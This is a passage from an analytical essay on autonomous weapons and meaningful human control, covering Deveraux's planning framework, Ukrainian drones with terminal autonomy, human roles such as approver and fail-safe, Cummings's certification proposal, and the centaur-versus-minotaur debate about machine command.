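Devitt gives a serious warning about her own model. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is a lot of evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in depth beforehand. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it won't deviate from the agreement. That only helps if the plan still suits the situation. A machine that follows an outdated plan perfectly may do more harm than a doctor who notices that the patient's condition has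 changed. And unlike patients, who sign their own directives, the people in the valley have not agreed to anything.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, is closer to ordinary staff work. The Pentagon's directive already requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. By Deveraux's account, a weapon that can't do so must get new instructions, or else destroy itself or return to base. But the directive mostly covers development and gives commanders little guidance on when to use such weapons. Deveraux would fill the gap with four requirements:

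- **Certification:** the people who plan or operate these missions train for them and earn a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** policy states which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** staff complete a checklist of flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact.
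- **Accountability:** units report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps through a database like the one the US military keeps for aviation accidents.

Under this framework, lawful planning by a certified staff would count as the "appropriate" human judgement that American policy requires. This would give commanders a clearer standard, but a completed checklist, like a logged approval, does not prove that anyone thought carefully.

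Deveraux's imagined missions show how much the target description matters. In one, drones circle over a stretch of ground as an aerial minefield and attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. The commander can switch them off to let other traffic through, which is an improvement on buried mines. In another, drones watch an enemy supply road and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three buses or an aid convoy would fit that description. Even with exact limits on place and time, the mission could still be dangerous because the target description is too broad. Deveraux also notes that some of these strikes could happen without anyone knowing, so investigators might have no report to start from.

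### Ukraine's drones and the last kilometre

The war in Ukraine has brought very tight advance limits into wide use. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers by live video until impact, but jamming often cuts the link near the target. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes one solution, which is to attach a module with a camera and a chip. The pilot flies towards the target and picks it on the screen, and the software locks on to it. If the link then fails, the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

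According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the AI flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 km/h, that would take 4 to 36 seconds. The pilot has already chosen one vehicle, and the drone has little time or space to find another. The pilot is in the loop, as when a fighter pilot fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft, although nobody can stop the drone after the link fails.

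Autonomous navigation has a large military benefit. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in March 2025 that it had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80% (Breaking Defense, 2025). These rates measure how often drones hit what they were aimed at, but don't show whether they were aimed at the right thing. Bondar's study for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, also found that software could recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. A longer range lets the pilot lock on before the drone reaches the jamming, but the pilot may then have to judge a smaller, less clear image.

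Published accounts show this kind of guidance spreading, and some describe more autonomous drones. In March 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. By October, War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, was describing drones that could identify and strike targets with minimal human intervention under heavy jamming. In June 2026, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch, and that armed forces probably did not want full autonomy. In August, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said that Ukraine increasingly used drones able to finish an attack after losing contact with the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

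In the most troubling case, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had used AI to choose its own target. The same article describes the Bumblebee, a drone used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, which can pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, although this doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv did so.

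An army can keep pilots in control of its drones despite jamming. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam, and they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

Drones that lock on to a pilot's chosen target support Wood's claim that control can come before the attack, but they are weak evidence for his larger claim about D-14 because a person has looked at the particular vehicle. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would be a closer test, if the report is right. However, the limits its users had set are unclear, and Wood assumes users who are trying to obey the law.

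### When the facts change after launch

The Dutch government has defended control before launch, which it calls the "wider loop". On this view, commanders exercise meaningful human control while planning the attack, even if nobody intervenes later. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) objects that this works only for *deliberate targeting*, in which planners already know that a target, such as a bridge, exists and where it is. It works badly for *dynamic targeting*, in which a weapon attacks targets that turn up during the mission, because nobody has judged those targets.

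Amoroso and Tamburrini worry most about weapons that loiter where civilians live. The state has a duty of care towards those civilians, but its commanders and operators can do nothing to fulfil it after launch. Even for a planned target, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to confirm before the attack that nothing important has changed. They would let some defensive weapons fire under supervision alone, but they think a weapon that nobody can approve or stop is never under meaningful human control.

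Boulanin and colleagues also warn that decisions made early in a weapon's life can't replace control at the point of use. This is a strong objection to relying on factory settings, but a weaker one to the order for the valley, which the commander wrote for one place on one night.

Defenders of advance limits can reply that tight limits leave less time for the facts to change and a smaller area where something unexpected could appear. US decisions about two weapons fit this argument. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army fired artillery shells that released small munitions, each searching a circle about 150 metres across for vehicles to attack. But the Pentagon never fielded the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a loitering weapon that had tested well. Deveraux cites the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, who said that leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks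 was too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew.

The reply is stronger against changing conditions than against targets of opportunity. In the valley, the 40-minute limit makes it less likely that a family will stop their car beside a radar after the survey. But if one of the weapons finds a radar at 02:25, nobody has judged that target, however short the search. The commander has judged only that any such radar in that valley, at that hour, would be worth destroying and unlikely to have civilians nearby. That judgement may be good enough for every radar in the valley if it is empty, but if people live there, the danger to them depends on exactly where the radar is, which the commander didn't know.

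The order could therefore set different rules for different parts of the valley. Where the survey found nobody, a weapon that lost its link could carry on. Within a few kilometres of the village, it would need an operator's approval to attack and would break off if the link failed. Commanders might resist this second rule because the enemy could protect its radars by parking them near the village and jamming the link.

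## Assigning roles by purpose and by skill

Rule-makers can decide what people should do by asking what purpose they serve. For example, an order that requires an operator's approval near a village, but not in an empty part of the same valley, assumes that the operator is there to protect civilians. If the operator were there so that somebody could answer for each attack, the order would be harder to defend, because somebody should answer for attacks in the empty part too. Rule-makers can also compare skills and give each task to the person or machine that does it better.

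### What people are there for

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army infantryman, distinguishes three roles. The *essential operator* does something the weapon can't work without, such as recognising the target. The *moral agent* judges whether the attack is right, for instance whether destroying a radar is worth the danger to people nearby. The *fail-safe* steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. One officer can fill all three roles in a single attack, but Scharre hopes automation will take over more of the essential operator's work and leave people free for the other two roles.

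Amoroso and Tamburrini also list three roles, but they replace the essential operator with a role concerned with blame. Their *fail-safe actor* keeps a faulty weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Their *accountability attractor* is someone a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon did something that would be a war crime. Their *moral agency enactor* makes sure that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

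They want a human fail-safe even for a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because machines make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have tricked image-recognition programs into labeling school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, errors a person would catch at a glance.

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), has the longest list, with nine reasons why rules in any field might put a person into an automated decision. Some are unflattering, such as using a "stand-in" to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, or a "warm body" to preserve a job.

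| Purpose | Scharre | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Crootof and colleagues | Which role serves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the machine can't | Essential operator | – | – | Approval, if the machine can't judge targets |
| Catch mistakes | Fail-safe | Fail-safe actor | Corrective | Both, given time and independent information |
| Limit harm in a breakdown | Fail-safe | Fail-safe actor | Resilience | Both |
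| Make the moral judgement | Moral agent | Moral agency enactor | Dignitary | Approval |
| Answer for the result | – | Accountability attractor | Accountability | Approval most clearly |
| Give reasons | – | – | Justificatory | Approval, if the person knows the reasons |
| Slow things down | – | – | Friction | Approval |
| Show that somebody has acted | – | – | Stand-in | Both, however badly people do it |
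| Keep people in work | – | – | Warm body | Both, however badly people do it |
| Link the machine to its users | – | – | Interface | Neither |

Supervision can serve the moral purpose too, but only if the supervisor considers every target, which is unlikely when six attacks start at once. It doesn't slow an attack, because the weapon doesn't wait for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini count slowness as a side benefit of human control, since weapons that react to each other at machine speed could start a conflict that nobody intended.

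People are probably least useful as a fail-safe where mistakes matter most. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight can work as a fail-safe in areas like traffic management, where errors are visible and officials can revisit a decision. In a crisis, people have less information and less time, and they correct fewer errors.

### When blame and error-catching conflict

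Suppose software proposes 120 targets an hour. A commander who mainly wants somebody to answer for each attack could have one officer approve them all, but that officer would have only 30 seconds per target.

A commander who mainly wants to catch errors might split each review among four specialists, who simultaneously check the photographs, the radio signals, the civilian records and the likely blast damage. If each specialist spent 30 seconds, the target would get two minutes of expert attention instead of the 30 seconds one reviewer would give it. But if the software proposed a school as a target and nobody noticed, each specialist could say that catching the error was someone else's job.

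Naming one person as responsible for each strike can also lead to blaming the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone", coined by the researcher M.C. Elish, for someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure the way the front of a car absorbs a crash. Their military example is the collision of the destroyer John S. McCain. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who had developed or installed the ship's confusing steering system faced any known consequences. Crootof and colleagues think a person can legitimately bear responsibility for a decision only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A meaningful approval requires nearly the same conditions, so an army can't create genuine accountability just by adding a signature.

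### A rule that changes with the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of control suits every weapon. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and set a strict default, but states could agree on exceptions.

| Level | What happens | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
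| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned attacks on known targets; attacks on people or crewed targets in places without civilians, such as some deserts |
| 4 | A program attacks and a person can stop it | Weapons that defend only against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program attacks and nobody has a part after activation | Almost nowhere |

A person is in the loop at both levels 2 and 3, but the default requires that person to do more than approve or reject one proposal. The exceptions would be if-then rules that depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, a person must supervise it and be able to override it. If a weapon loiters, learns in use or operates in a swarm, its behaviour is harder to predict, which is a reason to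 use level 1 or 2. The weapons over the valley loiter and look for moving radars, so a person would probably have to choose every target, even in the empty part of the valley.

The only exception at level 5 is for weapons so tightly limited in place and time that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. A salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves is acceptable because a person chose those tanks, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1. They would not make an exception for the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box" the operator has drawn on a map. The operator must believe that there are targets in the box, since the missile can't loiter, but the missile chooses among them.

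The Royal Air Force's original Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. This is good evidence that even a military user may consider a search area too loose a limit, at least in a war fought among civilians.

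The strict default requires whoever wants less human control to argue for it, which seems right for new and unfamiliar weapons. It could cause trouble for old ones, because a person would have to choose each target for a ship's last-ditch gun until states agreed on exceptions, and the Geneva talks have not led to treaty negotiations. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect states to accept exceptions for such guns, because hardly anyone objects to them. The exception for places without civilians is riskier, because it relies on somebody knowing that there are none. Civilians can be present even at sea, where the Vincennes was when it shot down an airliner.

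### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Engineers have usually assigned roles by skill instead. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many complex things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at".

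Fitts's list treats each task as a whole. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages, and pointed out that designers can automate each stage to a different degree:

- **gathering information**, as when sensors search the valley;
- **analysing it**, as when software labels a signal as a radar;
- **deciding**, as when someone selects the radar and approves the attack;
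- **acting**, as when the missile flies to the target.

For the degree of automation they used a version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
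8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale mainly describes decisions, so it fits the other stages only loosely. But the scale and the stages together describe a weapon much better than a label such as "in the loop" does. For example, a Ukrainian drone that locks on to a vehicle chosen by its pilot has little automation in the deciding stage and a lot in the acting stage.

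To choose a level of automation, designers first consider how it would affect the operator, including workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Then they consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended a lot of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided that it was reliable, but little for making high-risk decisions. This would suit many weapons too, but only if the automation is reliable, because a wrong label in the analysis misleads the officer who makes the decision.

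### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need. Her scheme extends one that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. The more uncertain the situation, the higher the level of reasoning a person or machine needs.

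| Kind of thinking | Example from flying | Could a machine do it, in her 2017 view? |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill:** quick, practised control | Keeping the aircraft on course | Yes, with good sensors |
| **Rule:** following a procedure | Working through a checklist after a fire warning | Often, but less well as uncertainty grows |
| **Knowledge:** imagining outcomes when no rule fits | Deciding to land on the Hudson River after both engines failed in 2009 | No |
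| **Expertise:** fast, intuitive judgement when uncertainty is greatest | Making a hard decision in seconds | No |

The same job can need different kinds of thinking in different places. A drone can navigate largely by rule because it has a map, a GPS position and few obstacles in the sky, but a driverless car has to guess what nearby cyclists will do next. Cummings applied this to weapons and concluded that a drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, but could not yet find one particular person and make sure the strike would kill nobody else.

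This is more useful than Fitts's list because a commander can ask how uncertain a mission is, whereas "judgement" is too vague to assign. But uncertainty can be hard to see from a desk. An attack on a building at known coordinates looks like a simple job for a machine, but it is simple only if the target file is correct.

### Two mistaken attacks and a plan to certify weapons

Cummings develops the point with two real attacks in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

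In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a nearby radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

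Cummings classifies the embassy bombing as a low-uncertainty mission because the target was a building that planners had chosen in advance. The pilot on such a mission mostly brings the bomb to the right point in the sky while watching for enemy missiles, and she doubts that this amounts to meaningful control. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit such a target from over 1,000 miles away, more accurately and without risking a pilot. She concludes that human control is most meaningful when someone gives final approval to the target.

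In the Black Hawk case, uncertainty was high because the pilots met a moving, unknown aircraft and had little time. People do badly in such conditions, but in 2019 Cummings thought machines would do worse. She showed that image-recognition software could fail on a school bus lying on its side, and battlefields are full of things in odd positions. She therefore thought people had to keep the job for the time being, but that armed forces would have an obligation to use machines if they ever proved better.

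She therefore wants to replace the demand for meaningful human control with *meaningful human certification*, in two layers:

- **The target.** A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions.
- **The weapon.** Its maker and the armed force that buys it prove by rigorous testing that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, that it responds to changing events within the rules of engagement, and that it resists hacking.

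Cummings would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents their weapons cause on the battlefield. Deveraux, who would have the planners and operators certified, likewise thinks policy should cover judgement throughout the engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation.

The target certificate is the weaker half of her proposal. People had already reviewed the Belgrade embassy target, and a Tomahawk would have hit it just as accurately as the bomb did. At Minab, cruise missiles hit a school that American records listed as military. Better weapons can't prevent this kind of error, and they may make it more common if they encourage planners to attack more targets with less review.

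The certificate for the weapon addresses a real problem, but it would be hard to earn. Suppose that trained pilots misidentify a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a machine errs less often, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those encounters would also have to resemble the next war, including an enemy trying to fool the machine. Cummings admits that engineers don't know how to test such software for every kind of error, or how to predict when it will misidentify something.

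A fair comparison between machines and people also has to assume that both have the same information. The F-15 pilots lacked a fact that a controller on the radar plane had. A machine without that fact might have fired too, and pilots who had it would probably have held fire. Getting the two controllers to talk would have been easier than building a machine that was better at identifying helicopters.

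### Joint systems make their own mistakes

Listing what people and machines each do well leaves out failures that arise from how they interact. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap". Policymakers see that machines lack judgement and people have it, so they add a person without considering how the two will affect each other. The result may combine human flexibility with machine speed, but it may equally combine human slowness with machine rigidity. They draw on Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who argued in 2002 that automation creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected, rather than simply compensating for a human weakness.

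The McCain collision shows how this can happen. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. This was sensible by Fitts's reasoning, which holds that a person should take over from an unreliable machine. But manual mode also removed several safeguards, and it allowed one steering station to take control from another without the sailors realising. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship turned unexpectedly and seemed impossible to steer. Nobody could have predicted this by comparing sailors with software, because the error came from a change of mode that neither helmsman understood.

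Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when an order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire. In both cases, a precaution against the machine's mistakes made a new human mistake possible.

Defenders of the skill approach can reply that designers should test the whole team instead of its parts. Cummings's certificate could cover the weapon and its crew together, and a realistic exercise might have exposed both the steering fault and the launcher order. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it give up the idea that a list can assign the tasks. Designers would have to try several arrangements and see which worked, and they would need a purpose to decide what counts as working. Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators say what they want the person to do before designing rules for the system.

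### Machine skill keeps moving

Any division of work by skill is also temporary. Fitts gave people the job of storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant parts, but computers have been better at this for decades. In 2017 Cummings cited programs that named objects correctly 60–70% of the time when there were 1,000 possible categories, but only 15.8% when there were 22,000. Such low accuracy was then a good reason to keep people in charge of recognising targets. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, had already warned that deciding which tasks to give machines would be a continual challenge as they improved.

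His own example no longer holds. In 2015 he recommended that armed forces learn from "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help, because such teams played better than people or computers alone. In the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast discussion with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he said that this was no longer true, and that in chess "the human just gets in the way". Even so, the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* still uses chess to argue that people and machines do better together.

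Bondar's study found that software used in Ukraine can now recognise targets from much farther away than before. In 2019 Cummings wrote that nobody was using offensive autonomous weapons in fast-changing battles, and that machines would not meet her standard in the near future. If LB.ua's report is right, by July 2026 the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had selected its own target.

The war in Ukraine shows that an army may hand a task to a machine long before anyone has demonstrated that the machine does it better. A strike on a petrol station doesn't prove that machines now choose targets better than pilots, and neither do the success rates of Ukrainian drones, which count only hits. The division of tasks can also shift back toward pilots. If the enemy learns to disguise its trucks or put out decoys, software that beat the pilots in May may be worse than they are by August, and its certificate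 would be out of date.

Better machines also change how useful a fail-safe is. Imagine an officer who stops 80% of wrong attacks but also mistakenly stops 2% of valid ones. Out of 10,000 proposals:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong attacks stopped | Valid attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 of 10 | about 200 of 9,990 |

The officer is equally skilled in both rows, but with the better machine, the officer stops about 25 valid attacks for every wrong one. Better machines may therefore eventually replace both the essential operator and the fail-safe. The case for an accountability attractor or a moral agent doesn't depend on who makes fewer errors, so it could still hold if people have some capacity for these roles that machines lack.

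### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre calls a team of people and machines a *centaur*, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. The person supplies flexible judgement and the machine supplies speed and precision. According to *Conscientious Centaurs*, most of the literature and most plans for future operations embrace teams of this general kind. Scharre's example is the C-RAM gun, which could fire by itself, but American doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft.

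Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think that a division by skill will often put the machine on top. They call the result a *minotaur*, which has a bull's head on a man's body. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Armed forces that want to win give each task to whichever does it better.
2. Machines are improving faster at tracking targets, setting priorities and planning than at crossing mud, loading guns or clearing buildings.
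3. So machines will increasingly choose the goals, and people will do the physical work of achieving them.
4. Minotaurs will beat centaurs in battle, so other armed forces will have to copy them.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that Amazon's warehouses already work this way, because software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. A military minotaur doesn't require a robot in command. If a soldier's headset marks someone as a threat, using data from drones and satellites that the soldier can't see, it may be reckless to disagree. In time, the headset's advice could have the force of an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, if its operators hardly ever overrule it. One could say the same of Maven's use in the Iran war, where it recommended targets and people planned and flew the strikes.

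The second step looks less secure than it did in 2023. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers using only drones and ground robots. If robots can do more of the physical work, fewer people will have to take orders from software. But that would not necessarily put people back in charge. Sparrow and Henschke expect that the advances robots need to cope with rough terrain would also make machines better at command.

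They also concede that the label depends on who is counted as part of the team. A squad that takes orders from software is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands several such squads, the company as a whole may be a centaur.

The moral arguments for minotaurs are that they might kill fewer of their own side by mistake, expose soldiers to less danger and win just wars. Against them, Sparrow and Henschke cite Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never be treated as mere tools, and the republican idea that nobody is free under another's arbitrary power. A machine that sends soldiers to die seems to violate both. Yet human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, sometimes without giving reasons, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to state the objections so that they condemn only machines, though they still feel that something would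 be wrong. They add that if a machine may not order our own soldiers into danger, it is hard to see why it may decide which enemy soldiers to kill.

In the US Army War College podcast, Scharre called the minotaur a compelling image of a future that people presumably don't want. He didn't dispute that machines might become better at many command tasks. He said accuracy and reliability may be all that matters for some tasks, such as driving, and that people should hand these over once machines are safer. But he said there may be other tasks that only people should do, even if machines can do them, and he thinks societies can choose how they use the technology.

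This reply assigns roles by purpose again, instead of by skill alone. It answers the claim that minotaurs are desirable better than the claim that they are coming. Sparrow pointed out that if an adversary commits fully to AI command and it works, it will be hard for anyone else to refuse on the grounds that taking orders from machines is dehumanising. Scharre accepted that a country that falls too far behind militarily could cease to exist. An army that reserves a task for people on principle must therefore be willing to fight somewhat less effectively, or persuade its enemies to accept the same limit.

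## Assigning roles by the capacities of an agent

An army that wants to reserve some tasks for people needs a reason that will still hold when machines improve. One proposal is that people should keep the tasks that require *agential capacities*, the capacities thought to make something an agent, such as forming intentions, deliberating and responding to reasons. These capacities concern how a result is produced, while skill is judged by the result itself, so a machine could become more skilled than a person without having them. For example, a weapon might distinguish military radars from civilian ones better than any officer without ever considering whether it should destroy one.

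The idea now appears in policy documents. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a 2025 report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which treats "human moral agency" as central to using military AI ethically and lawfully. The commission uses the term to mean people's capacity to judge right and wrong in context while staying responsible for their choices.

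### From pursuing goals to answering for one's acts

Philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent, but the capacities they mention can be roughly ordered from least to most demanding.

| Capacity | An officer deciding about a radar truck | The most a present-day weapon has |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Wants the radar out of action and works towards that | A search that continues until it finds a radar |
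| Forming intentions | Settles on an attack at 02:25 and arranges everything else around it | A stored plan that steers its later steps |
| Deliberating | Compares attacking now with waiting for the truck to leave town | Scores for several options, and a rule for choosing among them |
| Responding to reasons | Holds fire on seeing a family beside the truck | A reaction to facts its designers or its training prepared it for |
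| Moral understanding | Grasps why the family's deaths would matter | At best, correct answers about what is wrong |
| Answering for one's acts | Explains the decision, accepts blame and does better next time | A log that others can read |

On a *thin* account of agency, a weapon can have the first three capacities and part of the fourth. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) takes such an account from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their account, an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how its surroundings should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. A simple robot qualifies, and so does the Harpy, which compares radar signals with a library, has settings that specify which radars to destroy, and dives on such a radar when it finds one.

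On a *rich* account, the weapon lacks even the first three capacities and only imitates them. Dai's example of such an account is the philosopher Charles Taylor's, in which an agent makes choices in light of its own desires and purposes. The Harpy has settings, but it doesn't matter to the Harpy whether the radar survives. Dai concludes that, on this view, AI is not an agent at all.

Even on the thin account, not every agent is responsible for what it does. List and Pettit also require that the agent faces a choice that could be right or wrong, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai argues that current AI systems fail the third condition, because a system can contain a good moral judgement but have no power to act on it. The Harpy fails the second condition, because nothing in it judges whether an attack is right.

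### Agency without autonomy, and the reverse

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes between the autonomy of AI systems in government offices, meaning how much they do without human involvement, and their agency, meaning what they can perceive and affect. A program that scans new laws all day and posts summaries has a lot of autonomy but limited agency, because it can't alter any official record. A program that can alter those records, but only when an official triggers each step, has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

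Safin and Balta advise giving a system less agency as its autonomy rises, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. Commanders follow similar reasoning when they choose a small warhead and a short list of targets for a weapon they can't recall. But agency in this sense means only how much a system can affect, so a second missile would give a drone more agency without changing its row in the table.

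An agent or device can also have agency without much autonomy, or autonomy without much agency. A conscript who must obey every order has rich agency but little autonomy, while a landmine works without anyone's help but has almost no agency on any account. The paper *Autonomised harming* treats a machine's autonomy as a significant degree of independence from human agency that people have previously decided to give it, not as moral autonomy. An army can increase a weapon's autonomy in this sense simply by turning off its radio.

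### The capacity argument in three roles

The argument for giving a role to a person runs as follows, where C is one of the capacities in the table and R is a role such as approving attacks:

1. Some decisions to kill require capacity C.
2. Machines lack C.
3. A person in role R exercises C.
4. Therefore a person must fill role R.

The third premise requires the person to exercise the capacity, not just have it. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody in another role has already done what C requires. Without that assumption, the premises show that a person must be involved, but not at what point in the process.

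**Approval** fits the argument best. If C is moral understanding, an officer who sees the radar truck parked beside a queue outside a bakery can grasp what the attack would do to those people, and the weapon can't fire until the officer agrees. The fit depends on the officer having looked at the target. Someone who accepts a list of thirty targets in one click has, at most, exercised moral understanding about the list as a whole, rather than about each attack.

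**Supervision** fits less well, because a supervisor who has time to study only one of six attacks exercises C about only that one. Choosing which attack to study also takes judgement, but that is a judgement about how to spend 22 seconds, and the argument was about decisions to kill.

**Advance planning** gives people the best conditions for thinking. A commander with two days and a legal adviser can deliberate far more thoroughly than an officer at a screen. But the decision they deliberate about may not be the one that matters. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller holds that a person decides which kinds of people and objects a weapon will attack, although he accepts that nobody can know every target beforehand. In reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) questions whether programming a system in this way is the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

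Whether a commander can exercise a capacity before an attack seems to depend on the capacity. Commanders can deliberate in advance, and they can also reach much of the moral understanding they need, such as why it would be terrible to hit a bus. But they can't respond to a reason that doesn't exist yet. A commander who plans an attack on Tuesday can't respond to a tank crew that climbs out with its hands up on Thursday, though the plan can include instructions for the weapon to follow if its sensors recognise the gesture.

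### Does it matter why someone fires?

One objection to the first premise is that if a machine and a conscientious soldier would attack exactly the same targets, it isn't obvious what the soldier's inner life adds.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that the reasons behind a killing matter as well as the killing itself. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. He enlists when a state populated mostly by that group invades his country. He kills only enemy soldiers and obeys the laws of war, but he does it out of hatred. Most people would find something wrong with this, even though a decent soldier would have fired the same shots. Purves and his colleagues conclude that because a machine can't act for the right reasons, its decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect,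 even if they are otherwise as good as a person's or better.

The phrase "in at least one respect" makes this a modest claim. Someone could accept the deficiency and still use the weapon because it kills fewer civilians.

Others deny that the killing itself is deficient. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes two traditions in the ethics of killing. In one, the assessment of a killing depends on the agent's intentions, and in the other, on whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist is a bad man who killed people he was permitted to kill, and the machine doesn't even have his bad motives.

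Leveringhaus also points out that much accepted warfare would fail a test based on the attacker's state of mind. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at coordinates they had been given and went home without seeing whom they had hit. He finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. This may be a reason to think worse of high-altitude bombing, but anyone who accepts such bombing can't easily object to a machine on the ground that it doesn't appreciate what it is doing.

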